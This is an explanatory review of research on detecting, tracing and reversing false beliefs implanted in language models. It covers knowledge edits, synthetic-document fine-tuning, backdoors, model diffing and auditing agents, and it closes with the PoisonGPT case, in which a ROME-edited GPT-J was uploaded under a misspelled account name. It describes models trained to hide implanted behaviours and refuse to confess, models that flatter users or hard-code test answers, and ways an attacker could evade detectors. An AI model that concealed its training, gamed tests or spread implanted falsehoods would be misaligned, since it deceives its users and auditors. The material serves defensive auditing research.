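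Adversarial probes do better, but they need labelled examples that someone auditing another person's model wouldn't have. For each false implant they tested, Slocum and colleagues could train a probe on 19 other false implants and 20 true ones in the same model. They knew the correct labels because they had implanted them all themselves.

An auditor could instead screen thousands of fact-checked claims for any that the model represents incorrectly. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on eleven small unaltered models in *Latent Fact-Checking*, but they wanted to detect misinformation in the claims, not inspect the models. They used 200 labelled claims from each of three collections to find a direction for falsehood and train a small classifier, then tested it on 100 more.

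On short political claims, accuracy with Gemma-3-4B was 79%, compared with 57% for a prompting baseline. Results were weaker on a dataset that fact-checkers had labeled using evidence from the web. With 100 test claims, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

That is a real improvement for fact-checking, but it would produce far too many false alarms in an audit. At 79% accuracy, a screen of 1,000 claims would misjudge about 210 of them even in a model that nobody had tampered with. Some of these would be errors by the classifier, and others would be ordinary mistakes that the model had picked up from its training text. The probe can't distinguish either kind from an implanted lie.

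Probes seem better suited to watching a model change over time. Churina and colleagues trained them on models before and after further training on false text. They define a belief shift as a change in the model's internal representation from favouring a true statement to favouring a false one, and note that this may happen before its answers visibly change. A developer who saved copies throughout training could monitor a list of important facts this way, but a user who downloads only the finished model has no earlier copy to compare it with.

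## Finding an edit when the original model is missing

Someone who downloads a model from a sharing site may have no original to compare it with, because the uploader may not have named it or may have started from a private version. An auditor then has only the suspect model to examine. Knowledge edits often make a model unusually confident in the new answer and leave an unusually strong pattern in one weight matrix.

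### Checking one fact at a time

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues first defined the task of detecting edits in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They edited facts in GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, making 1,000 edits in each setting, and kept the edits that worked. They then asked about each fact in new words and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Trained on 126 labelled facts, a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees could tell edited facts from untouched ones.

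The classifier's scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edits with the share of edits that were flagged. Guessing scores about 50%. The classifier scored 91 to 98% on ROME edits and 74 to 89% on MEMIT edits, but only 54 to 81% on edits made with MEND or MALMEN, which train a separate network to calculate the change. ROME and MEMIT sharply raise the probability of the new answer and mostly leave other answers unchanged. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN raises its confidence in edited facts only slightly.

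The confidence signal may be weaker in newer models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared the average probability of the original answer before a ROME edit with that of the new answer afterwards. In GPT-2 XL, the two averages were 4.5% and 87%. In the three-billion-weight LLaMA-3.2, they were about 0.002% and 0.02%, so the new answer was still very unlikely despite the tenfold increase. Still, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a lightweight classifier can detect both ROME and MEMIT edits.

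A classifier needs labelled examples, but an auditor doesn't know which facts somebody edited. The auditor can get these examples by making practice edits in a related model. Classifiers trained on edits in GPT2-XL worked almost as well on edits in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, scoring 95% on one set of ROME edits, compared with 97% in GPT2-XL itself. For at least some editing methods, the auditor must also guess the type of facts correctly. With MALMEN, classifiers trained on one dataset of facts scored 26% and 7% on another.

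The bigger difficulty, as with truth probes, is that the auditor has to supply the facts to check, and false alarms add up. Even the best result, for ROME edits on GPT-J, implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of untouched facts. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10,000 facts in a model with one edit would get about 140 false alarms. In their later position paper, Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that weak results in some settings and the need for suitable training and test facts limit the practical benefit.

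An edit may also be a legitimate correction. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore extends the task to sorting edits into five types, including misinformation, bias and ordinary factual updates. Here too, the auditor must already have a list of facts to sort.

### Reading the implanted answer out of a matrix

EditScope, a method introduced in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needs no list of facts. Normally a model's weights stay fixed while its input changes. EditScope keeps the input fixed and changes one matrix:

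1. The researchers make 600 practice edits, each of which produces one altered copy of the same matrix.
2. They add five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary and always use these as the input.
3. They put one altered matrix at a time into the model and train the other weights in a single layer until the model outputs the answer implanted by that edit.

After this training, they insert a new altered matrix and read the model's output. If an attacker used ROME to make a model generate the claim that vaccines contain microchips, the output should be "microchips", even though nobody asked about vaccines.

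The table shows how often the method produced the right answer, in percent. The practice edits covered 20 relations, such as a person's employer or native language, and the researchers also tested 11 relations that the practice edits had not covered. (r-ROME is a revised version of ROME.)

| Editing method | Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
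| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| r-ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The researchers think EditScope works because editing makes the new answer far more prominent in the matrix than an ordinary fact. Training worked best on the edited layer or one before it, and accuracy fell as the trained layer got further past the edited one. AlphaEdit avoids making the answer so prominent, which would explain why EditScope almost completely fails on it.

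These high accuracies depend on more than the suspect file, because every practice edit started from a clean copy of the same matrix. An auditor who has that copy can subtract it from the suspect matrix, which exposes the whole change. Without it, the auditor would have to make practice edits in the suspect model, so every practice matrix would also contain the suspect edit. The researchers did not test that situation. The practice and test edits also came from a dataset with only 749 different answers, so EditScope may have seen many of the test answers during training.

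"Microchips" is only part of the claim. To recover the relation, the researchers trained another classifier on compressed versions of the altered matrices. It was right at least 92% of the time when choosing between two relations. With 30 relations, accuracy fell to 65% on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with under 4% for guessing. The auditor would still have to find the subject, perhaps by asking the model many questions that "microchips" could answer.

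### Why a strong edit stands out

Removing an edit doesn't require knowing what it says. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

- vᵢ is an input direction, and uᵢ is the output direction that the matrix sends it to.
- σᵢ, the singular value, is the strength of that pattern. The list runs from strongest to weakest.
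- Each term is a rank-one matrix, which is also the form of the change that ROME adds. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

If ROME's change is much stronger than anything else in the matrix, it should appear almost unaltered as the first term.

A toy case shows how this works. The original matrix is again the identity, and the edit greatly strengthens its response to the input (1, 0):

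```
original   | 1  0 |     edit   | 9  0 |     edited   | 10  0 |
           | 0  1 |            | 0  0 |              |  0  1 |
```

The edited matrix has two components, one of strength 10 for the input (1, 0) and one of strength 1 for the input (0, 1). The auditor sees that the first is suspiciously strong and drops it:

```
after dropping the top component   | 0  0 |
                                   | 0  1 |
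```

The edit is gone, and the input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But (1, 0) now gives (0, 0), whereas the original matrix gave (1, 0). The component of strength 10 contained 9 from the edit and 1 from the original, and dropping it removed both. A perfect repair would reduce the strength from 10 to 1, but the edited matrix doesn't show that the original strength was 1.

A weaker edit is harder to separate from the original content. The earlier toy example of ROME changed the identity matrix so that (1, 0) gave (0, 1), which left the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). SVD finds only one component in that matrix, with a strength of about 1.4, so dropping it would leave only zeros. Real matrices have thousands of components and lose much less when an auditor drops a few, but an edit can still blend with the original content.

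The edit separates more cleanly in some models than in others. For ROME edits, the researchers measured how closely each component's direction matched the edit's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In GPT2-XL, the first component scored 0.98. In GPT-J, the first two scored 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama 3, the first four scored 0.20 to 0.37, so the edit was spread across several components.

### Removing the edit and recovering the old answer

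The researchers removed between 1 and 15 of the strongest components from matrices edited with ROME, then asked each model about the edited fact. They measured how often it still gave the implanted answer and how often the first token of its answer matched the original model's. The figures below are percentages, except the number of components.

| Model | Implanted answer after dropping one | Original answer after dropping one | Best recovery of original answer | Components dropped for best recovery | Implanted answer at that point |
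|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 7 | 87 | 94.5 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-J | 61 | 32 | 80 | 14 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 | 32 | 63 | 12 | 26 |

In every model, removing the implanted answer worked more often than recovering the original, as the toy case would suggest. In Llama 3, dropping 15 components removed the implanted answer in about 94% of cases but restored the original in only 80%. In the other cases where the implanted answer was gone, the model gave a third answer. For example, the original model gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, the edited one as Belgian, and the repaired one as American. In Qwen2.5, the edit remained in about a quarter of cases. One repaired copy still named Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

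"Original" here means the model's output before the edit, whether or not it was true. For example, Llama 3 originally gave the New York Mets, a baseball team, when asked where the footballer Tim Tebow plays, and the repaired model gave the New York Jets. The score counts "footballer" as wrong if the original answer was "soccer player". But it checks only one token, so it can also count an answer as correct when the rest of it differs from the original.

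The repair did little damage to the model's other abilities. On six tests of language understanding and general knowledge, repaired copies of Llama 3 did about as well as the edited copies. When asked about the edited facts, their overall distribution of possible answers also moved back towards the original model's.

Other editing methods require dropping very different numbers of components. For MEND edits on GPT-J, dropping one component restored 71% of the original answers, but dropping two restored only 11%. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result was 64%, which required dropping 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. The researchers found these numbers by checking against the original answers, which an auditor wouldn't have. An auditor could calibrate the method on practice edits, but would first have to guess which editing method the attacker used.

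This probably explains some of the disagreement about whether edits are reversible. "Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing" concludes that changes to the weights are hard to undo without the original model. That conclusion is too pessimistic for ROME edits on the models above, but reasonable for an edit of unknown type.

The same decomposition can also help detect whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers took 100 random passages from Wikipedia and had the model continue each one for five tokens, once with the full matrix and once for each number of dropped components from 1 to 15. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with one edited by ROME. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84.

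A simpler test compares the rows of a matrix with one another. In the two GPT models, ROME pushes more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, so they become much more alike than the rows in unedited layers. In Llama 3, it pushes about half the rows one way and half the other, and the test doesn't detect the edit.

### Does the original fact survive?

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT mostly suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it everywhere, so a repair may be able to bring it back. They used thousands of practice edits to train a single mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix, and then applied it to edits that were not used in training. The mask switched off 4.5 to 15% of the matrix's weights and made the original answer more probable than the implanted one in 68 to 82% of cases.

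A mask that works on new facts can't store their answers, so the answers must come from elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that edits send an unusually strong signal from the edited layer, which attention in later layers amplifies. The mask removed this effect. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that later attention heads still encode the original answer. When Holmov and colleagues left the mask on while making new ROME edits, the edits' success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. The mask offers little protection for an open-weight model, though, since an attacker can remove it.

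An auditor can also recover the old answer without changing the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, used 1,000 practice edits and the original model's answers to train a prefix of 16 vectors that can be placed before any question. Using the trained prefix doesn't require the original model. On new edits made with five methods in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, it restored the original model's top answer 80% of the time on average. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which an auditor could type into a chat window, did so 49% of the time.

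The prefix worked on AlphaEdit too, restoring 85% of the original answers in Llama 3. It also transferred fairly well between editing methods, so the auditor may not need to know which one the attacker used.

But the prefix also seems to help unedited models recall facts. When Baser and colleagues used their prefixes on such models, the average share of correct answers rose from 36% to 55%. An auditor who sees a wrong answer become right therefore can't tell whether the prefix bypassed an edit or just helped the model remember.

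In the earlier Windows Mobile example, the original answer did not return after further training on unrelated text made the edit fade. That training wasn't aimed at restoring any particular answer, but these masks and prefixes are trained to recover the original one. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular place.

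### Reversing one edit and keeping another

An edited model may contain corrections worth keeping, and dropping the strongest components removes those too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only selected edits. They multiply each number in the strongest components' vectors u and v by its own gate, a value between 0 and 1 that can leave the number almost unchanged or nearly remove it. They then rescale each vector to its original length.

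Without the original model, the method has no record of the right answers, so it first makes a rough repair by dropping the strongest components altogether. It then trains the gates until the model's answers about the selected facts match those of the roughly repaired model. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and similar methods make their edits.

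In one experiment, the researchers made 100 false edits with ROME and tried to reverse 50 of them. They compared the gates with two alternatives, the rough repair and editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the original model's for those 50 facts and the edited model's for the rest.

| Model | Method | Selected edits: matches original | Other edits: matches edited model |
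|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Drop the strongest components | 95 | 21 |
| GPT2-XL | Gates | 96 | 74 |
| GPT2-XL | Edit the facts back | 85 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | Drop the strongest components | 84 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | Gates | 84 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | Edit the facts back | 81 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Drop the strongest components | 79 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gates | 76 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B | Edit the facts back | 76 | 91 |

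The gates preserve far more of the other edits than the rough repair does. The simpler method of editing the facts back preserves even more of them on this dataset, but on a second dataset it preserves only 47% in GPT2-XL, compared with 77% for the gates. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new edits to the same subjects damage the old ones.

Before any reversal, 21 to 31% of the answers about the selected facts already matched the original model's, because the researchers reworded the questions and the edits did not always carry over to the new wording. The improvement is therefore smaller than the final percentages. Edits that span several layers were also harder to separate. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the gates restored 59% of the selected answers and preserved 55% of the others.

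Selective reversal depends on someone first finding the edits and deciding which are harmful. Mistakes at that stage carry over into the reversal, and Jiang and colleagues did not study how much harm they do. If a classifier wrongly flagged an untouched fact, the gates would be used to restore an answer that had never changed.

### Fine-tuning leaves a different trace

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker used a known kind of edit, and much of it assumes that the auditor knows which layers the attacker changed. An attacker can evade EditScope by using AlphaEdit, or evade methods that rely on finding a single strong pattern by training the model on false documents.

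*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning makes only small changes to a matrix's existing components, so there is no oversized component to drop. LoRA's correction to each matrix, by contrast, adds strong new components unlike any in the original, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) shows that they appear only once the correction is strong enough, and a formula predicts the required strength to within a factor of two for 82% of layers.

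Slocum and colleagues used LoRA for synthetic document finetuning, so their models may well contain intruder dimensions. But identifying these dimensions requires comparing them with the original model's components, and finding them wouldn't show that someone had implanted a false belief, because plenty of people use LoRA for harmless purposes. Earlier work described in *The Intruder Threshold* found that adjusting the strength of intruder dimensions can restore a model's previous behaviour. We don't yet know whether that would remove a false belief implanted by documents.

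Another approach is to train a network to read a model's weights directly. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 4,000 tiny language models, half of them fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA. The best network distinguished the fine-tuned models from the rest with 86% accuracy. These models had three to five million weights, over a thousand times fewer than Llama 3 8B, and all were first trained on the same small collection of Shakespeare. The network also detects only whether a model was fine-tuned, and almost every chatbot has been. Finding out what the fine-tuning taught is much easier with the original model, and *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports recovering implanted facts word for word that way.

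## Comparing a suspect model with its original

The original of an altered model is often public, so an auditor can download it and examine only the differences between the two models. Researchers call this model diffing.

### Comparing the weights

Comparing the two models' weights shows whether someone has changed them, but not why. If the weights match, a strange answer must have some other cause, such as a prompt, steering or a mistake in the original model. If they differ, someone may have trained the model to believe something false about vaccines, or just to summarise emails better.

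Subtracting the original weights from the new ones shows which weights changed. If only one matrix has changed, as after a ROME edit, the auditor has good reason to suspect an edit to a single fact. Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, so the difference consists of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used singular value decomposition to find the strongest output directions in each layer's change, then translated those directions into words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. They tested this on copies of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words the lens produced. They also tried methods that compare activations or outputs, and no single method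 caught every case.

These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they came from the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, notes the related problem that an unusual feature in a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily come from the fine-tuning.

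In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the altered model describe its own changes. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on artificial weight changes with known descriptions. When they attached the adapter to another fine-tuned copy of the same model, the copy described what its fine-tuning had changed. The descriptions were accurate in two tests, on hidden behaviours and newly learned knowledge, but the researchers present the work only as a proof of concept.

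### The Activation Difference Lens

Another approach runs both models on the same text and compares their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a method of this kind, the Activation Difference Lens, which has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the suspected training, and record the activations at the middle layer.
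2. For each text, subtract the original model's activation from the altered model's. Average the results over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words.
4. Steer the altered model with it and read what the model writes.

The averaging in the second step can be written as:

δ = average of (h_altered − h_original)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. On one text, the original model gives (2, 5) and the altered model gives (5, 6). On another, they give (7, 1) and (10, 0). The differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average (3, 0). The changes in the second number cancel out, leaving the shift in the first number that the altered model makes regardless of the text.

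The researchers used two existing tools to translate δ into words. The *logit lens* applies the model's final table of weights directly to the vector, skipping the remaining layers. *Patchscope*, which worked better, gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserts the vector at the end, and records which word the model predicts as the next copy. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake claims, the top results included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Across the groups of models tested, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words at the best position were relevant to the training.

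In the last step, the researchers added δ to the altered model's activations at every token, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. When they asked the cake model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it instead began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Steering exaggerates a tendency the altered model already has, so the output can closely resemble the training documents, which the auditor has never seen.

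### How much the readings help an auditing agent

The researchers tested the lens on 33 altered models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had false facts implanted by SDF, with each of five sets of facts used separately on four models. The sets included the cake claims, the Kansas vote and the approval of Relyvrio. Six other models had been trained to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

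An auditing agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, had to work out what each model had been trained on. It received the translated words and the model's answers to 20 ordinary prompts, with and without steering. It could also ask both the altered and the original model a few questions. For comparison, a second agent received only the unsteered answers and could chat with both models. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

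| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad subject (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the researchers must have calculated the 1% on some other basis.)

The agent with the lens did far better without asking any questions than the chat agent did with 50. The chat agents did well on the models with a secret word because those models' replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game, so the agents' success rate on the other models was probably below 39%. Replacing GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference, and neither did changing the grader.

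An auditor may not have the original chatbot from before it was altered, but developers often also publish a base model, the version from before chat training. For five SDF implants in each of two models, the researchers compared the altered chatbot with this base model. The difference included the effects of all the developer's chat training as well as those of the false documents. The traces were fainter but still readable, and the agent's grades were not significantly different.

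### Finding the subject and finding the false claim

For a model trained on the cake claims, an agent earned a grade of 2 by working out that the training was about baking cakes. Higher grades required identifying some of the specific claims, such as baking at 450°F. Each set of false facts contained 5 to 15 such claims. In one example, the agent reported "technical culinary instruction" with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms and professional dessert protocols, and got a 3.

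A model trained on thousands of documents that correctly gave 350°F as the baking temperature would presumably produce the word "culinary" too. The researchers also found partly readable traces in models that others had adapted to ordinary specialist subjects, so a trace is not evidence that a model was trained on false claims. Controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help, for example by comparing an SDF model trained on false claims about cakes with one trained on true claims.

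Knowing the subject of the false beliefs is still very useful. An auditor who suspects they are about baking cakes can ask both models about ingredients, times and temperatures, and see where the answers differ. If one model gives 350°F and the other 450°F, the auditor can check a cookbook to see which is right.

The auditing agent could do the same with its five questions, but they raised the share of high grades only from 24% to 30%. Five is very few, and grades improved with more questions. Neither percentage is the share of implanted lies that the agent found, because both cover all 33 models, including the one that expresses a love of cats, and the grading scheme varied with the type of model.

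*Reading the Finetuning Prior* grades false-fact models more strictly. A phrase such as "baking techniques" scores only 2. Naming the central item, such as the drug or the main temperature, scores 3, and a score of 5 requires at least five specific names, numbers or mechanisms. This is closer to what an auditor of false beliefs needs, since "something about a drug" could describe any medical chatbot.

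### Why unrelated text reveals the training

Five tokens of a random web page can reveal that a model was trained on documents about cakes. "Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences" attributes this to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training texts that don't hold elsewhere. Every document in the training set is about the same subject, so a model that always gives cake-related words a higher probability will predict all of them slightly better. Nothing in the training discourages it from doing the same on other text.

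The researchers tested this by removing the lean. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the altered model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activation. In the toy example, δ is (3, 0), so only the first number changes. The altered model's (5, 6) becomes (2, 6), with the 2 taken from the original model's (2, 5). They then measured how well the altered model predicted the text.

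If the model had overfitted, replacing these directions should make its predictions worse on the false documents and better on ordinary web text. Predictions on the false documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models. They got slightly worse in the Gemma model, but replacing other directions did about as much harm, so that result is weak evidence either way. For comparison, the researchers also used the differences between randomly chosen activations as directions, and replacing these had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models.

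The traces are weaker when the training is less narrow, and ordinary chatbot training leaves few or none. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to interpret. An auditor who finds no traces can't conclude that a model has no implanted beliefs.

### Comparing what the two models predict

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, without using their activations. A typical run uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the software lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the original and the altered model, then counts how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists. A model trained on cake documents may give "cake" a higher score than the original does at nearly every position, even where it would never write the word.

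This method needs only the output scores, but both models must split text into the same tokens. It found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens in every comparison Kocher and colleagues ran, and an auditing agent given those words got higher grades.

They also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B into which other researchers had implanted 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One is that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens still included "chocolate" and related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. With Spanish text as input, the method also produced the names of colours, which fits a belief that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words.

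However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs. They matched "aluminum" to the belief that reward models want the atomic number after the name of any element, which an auditor could hardly guess from the word alone. So "a third of the beliefs" refers only to the subjects of those beliefs, and an auditor would still have to find out what the model believes about each subject.

Some of the words reflect the format of the training texts rather than their content. In a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another mostly about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the synthetic documents. A group like the third could be a useful clue that someone had used SDF, though many genuine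 documents also have headings in capitals.

### Tools that describe activations in sentences

Several newer tools produce sentences instead of lists of words, which leave the auditor to work out how the words fit together. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations replace a few dummy tokens in the oracle's prompt, and a question follows them, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" Each oracle trained on about a million examples, learning to describe hidden instructions, classify text and guess the words before or after an activation.

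When Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between an original model and one trained on bad advice, it identified the type of advice about as well as the Activation Difference Lens did. Both averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject.

A harder test measured whether oracles could recover specific facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport, drink and so on. They then ran each altered model on "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for open-weight models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time.

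But the fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time. So an oracle is worth using mainly when the model conceals something or the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Even then, Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often make wrong guesses without indicating any uncertainty.

An oracle can also seem to read a model's internal state without learning anything about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle could recover the surrounding words from an activation and base its answer on them. The biography test avoids this because the prompt contains only a name.

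*Natural language autoencoders* need no labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Closer matches earn a higher reward, so the description has to carry information about the activation, though some of its details can be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might mention one of its kings who does not appear in the text. The researchers trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

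The researchers tested this tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same 52 false beliefs about reward models. Anthropic had implanted the beliefs through synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, then trained the model to act on most of them and conceal why. Auditing agents with the tool could work out that the model was exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, without seeing any of its training data. Some descriptions even named the Oxford study, which is encouraging because it means the tool recovered part of the invented story and not just its subject. But the tool didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours. The researchers also had to train it on the altered model first, which takes much more work than subtracting activations.

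Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared these tools on three Qwen2.5-7B models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The average grades, out of 5, were:

| Tool | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
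| Chat only, up to five prompts | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only briefly. The agent reading them often took the genre to be the main finding. With only three models, the order of the top two could easily change, since the oracle won clearly on the financial advice model and lost on the other two. None of the three had an implanted false fact, so the ranking may not hold for models that have one.

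### What chat alone can reveal

Chat has looked weak so far, but most of those agents asked only a few questions. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two models' answers and describe the differences. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and the descriptions were usually more general. An auditor who can question both models may therefore learn a lot about how their overall behaviour differs without looking inside either one.

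*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing agents on a larger scale, using 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that described it, and half from sample conversations. All were then trained not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. None of the tools compared the altered model with the original.

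| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. All three either take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering a question or push it into an answer it would normally avoid. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

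Models trained on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit. With the raw-text tool, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 83 to 87% of attempts, probably because these models, given an empty prompt, readily produce text resembling their training documents. Anyone running an open-weight model can use this approach, since they can feed the model raw text, which users of a chat website usually can't do.

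Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on comparable models trained on conversations, and slightly lowered success on models with the stronger training against confession.

An agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool finds, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text without the helper, it never tried to do so. In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. More capable agents may make better use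 of such evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

The behaviours in AuditBench also differ from false beliefs in how often they appear. Ordinary chat was enough to expose flattery, because a flattering model flatters in almost every conversation. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F may seem normal until someone asks about cakes. Chat should therefore work much better on a false belief once another method has revealed its subject.

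## Tampered models in public, and what provenance checks can prove

To compare a suspect model with its original, you have to know which model the original was and have a genuine copy of it. Most users never make this comparison. They choose a model by its name and description on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload one. In 2023, a small security company set out to demonstrate how risky this is.

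### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how Mithril Security changed a model's answer about the moon landing. The company started with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with ROME, a method that rewrites one fact in one weight matrix. The request took a few lines of code, which gave the subject as "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer as Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space.

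They uploaded the edited model to an account called EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI. In their imagined scenario, a school downloads it as a history tutor, and it tells a student who asks about the moon landing that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The model answers other questions normally.

Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but one question about Apollo 11 might well have exposed it. Their stronger argument is that testers would have to keep thinking of the right questions in advance.

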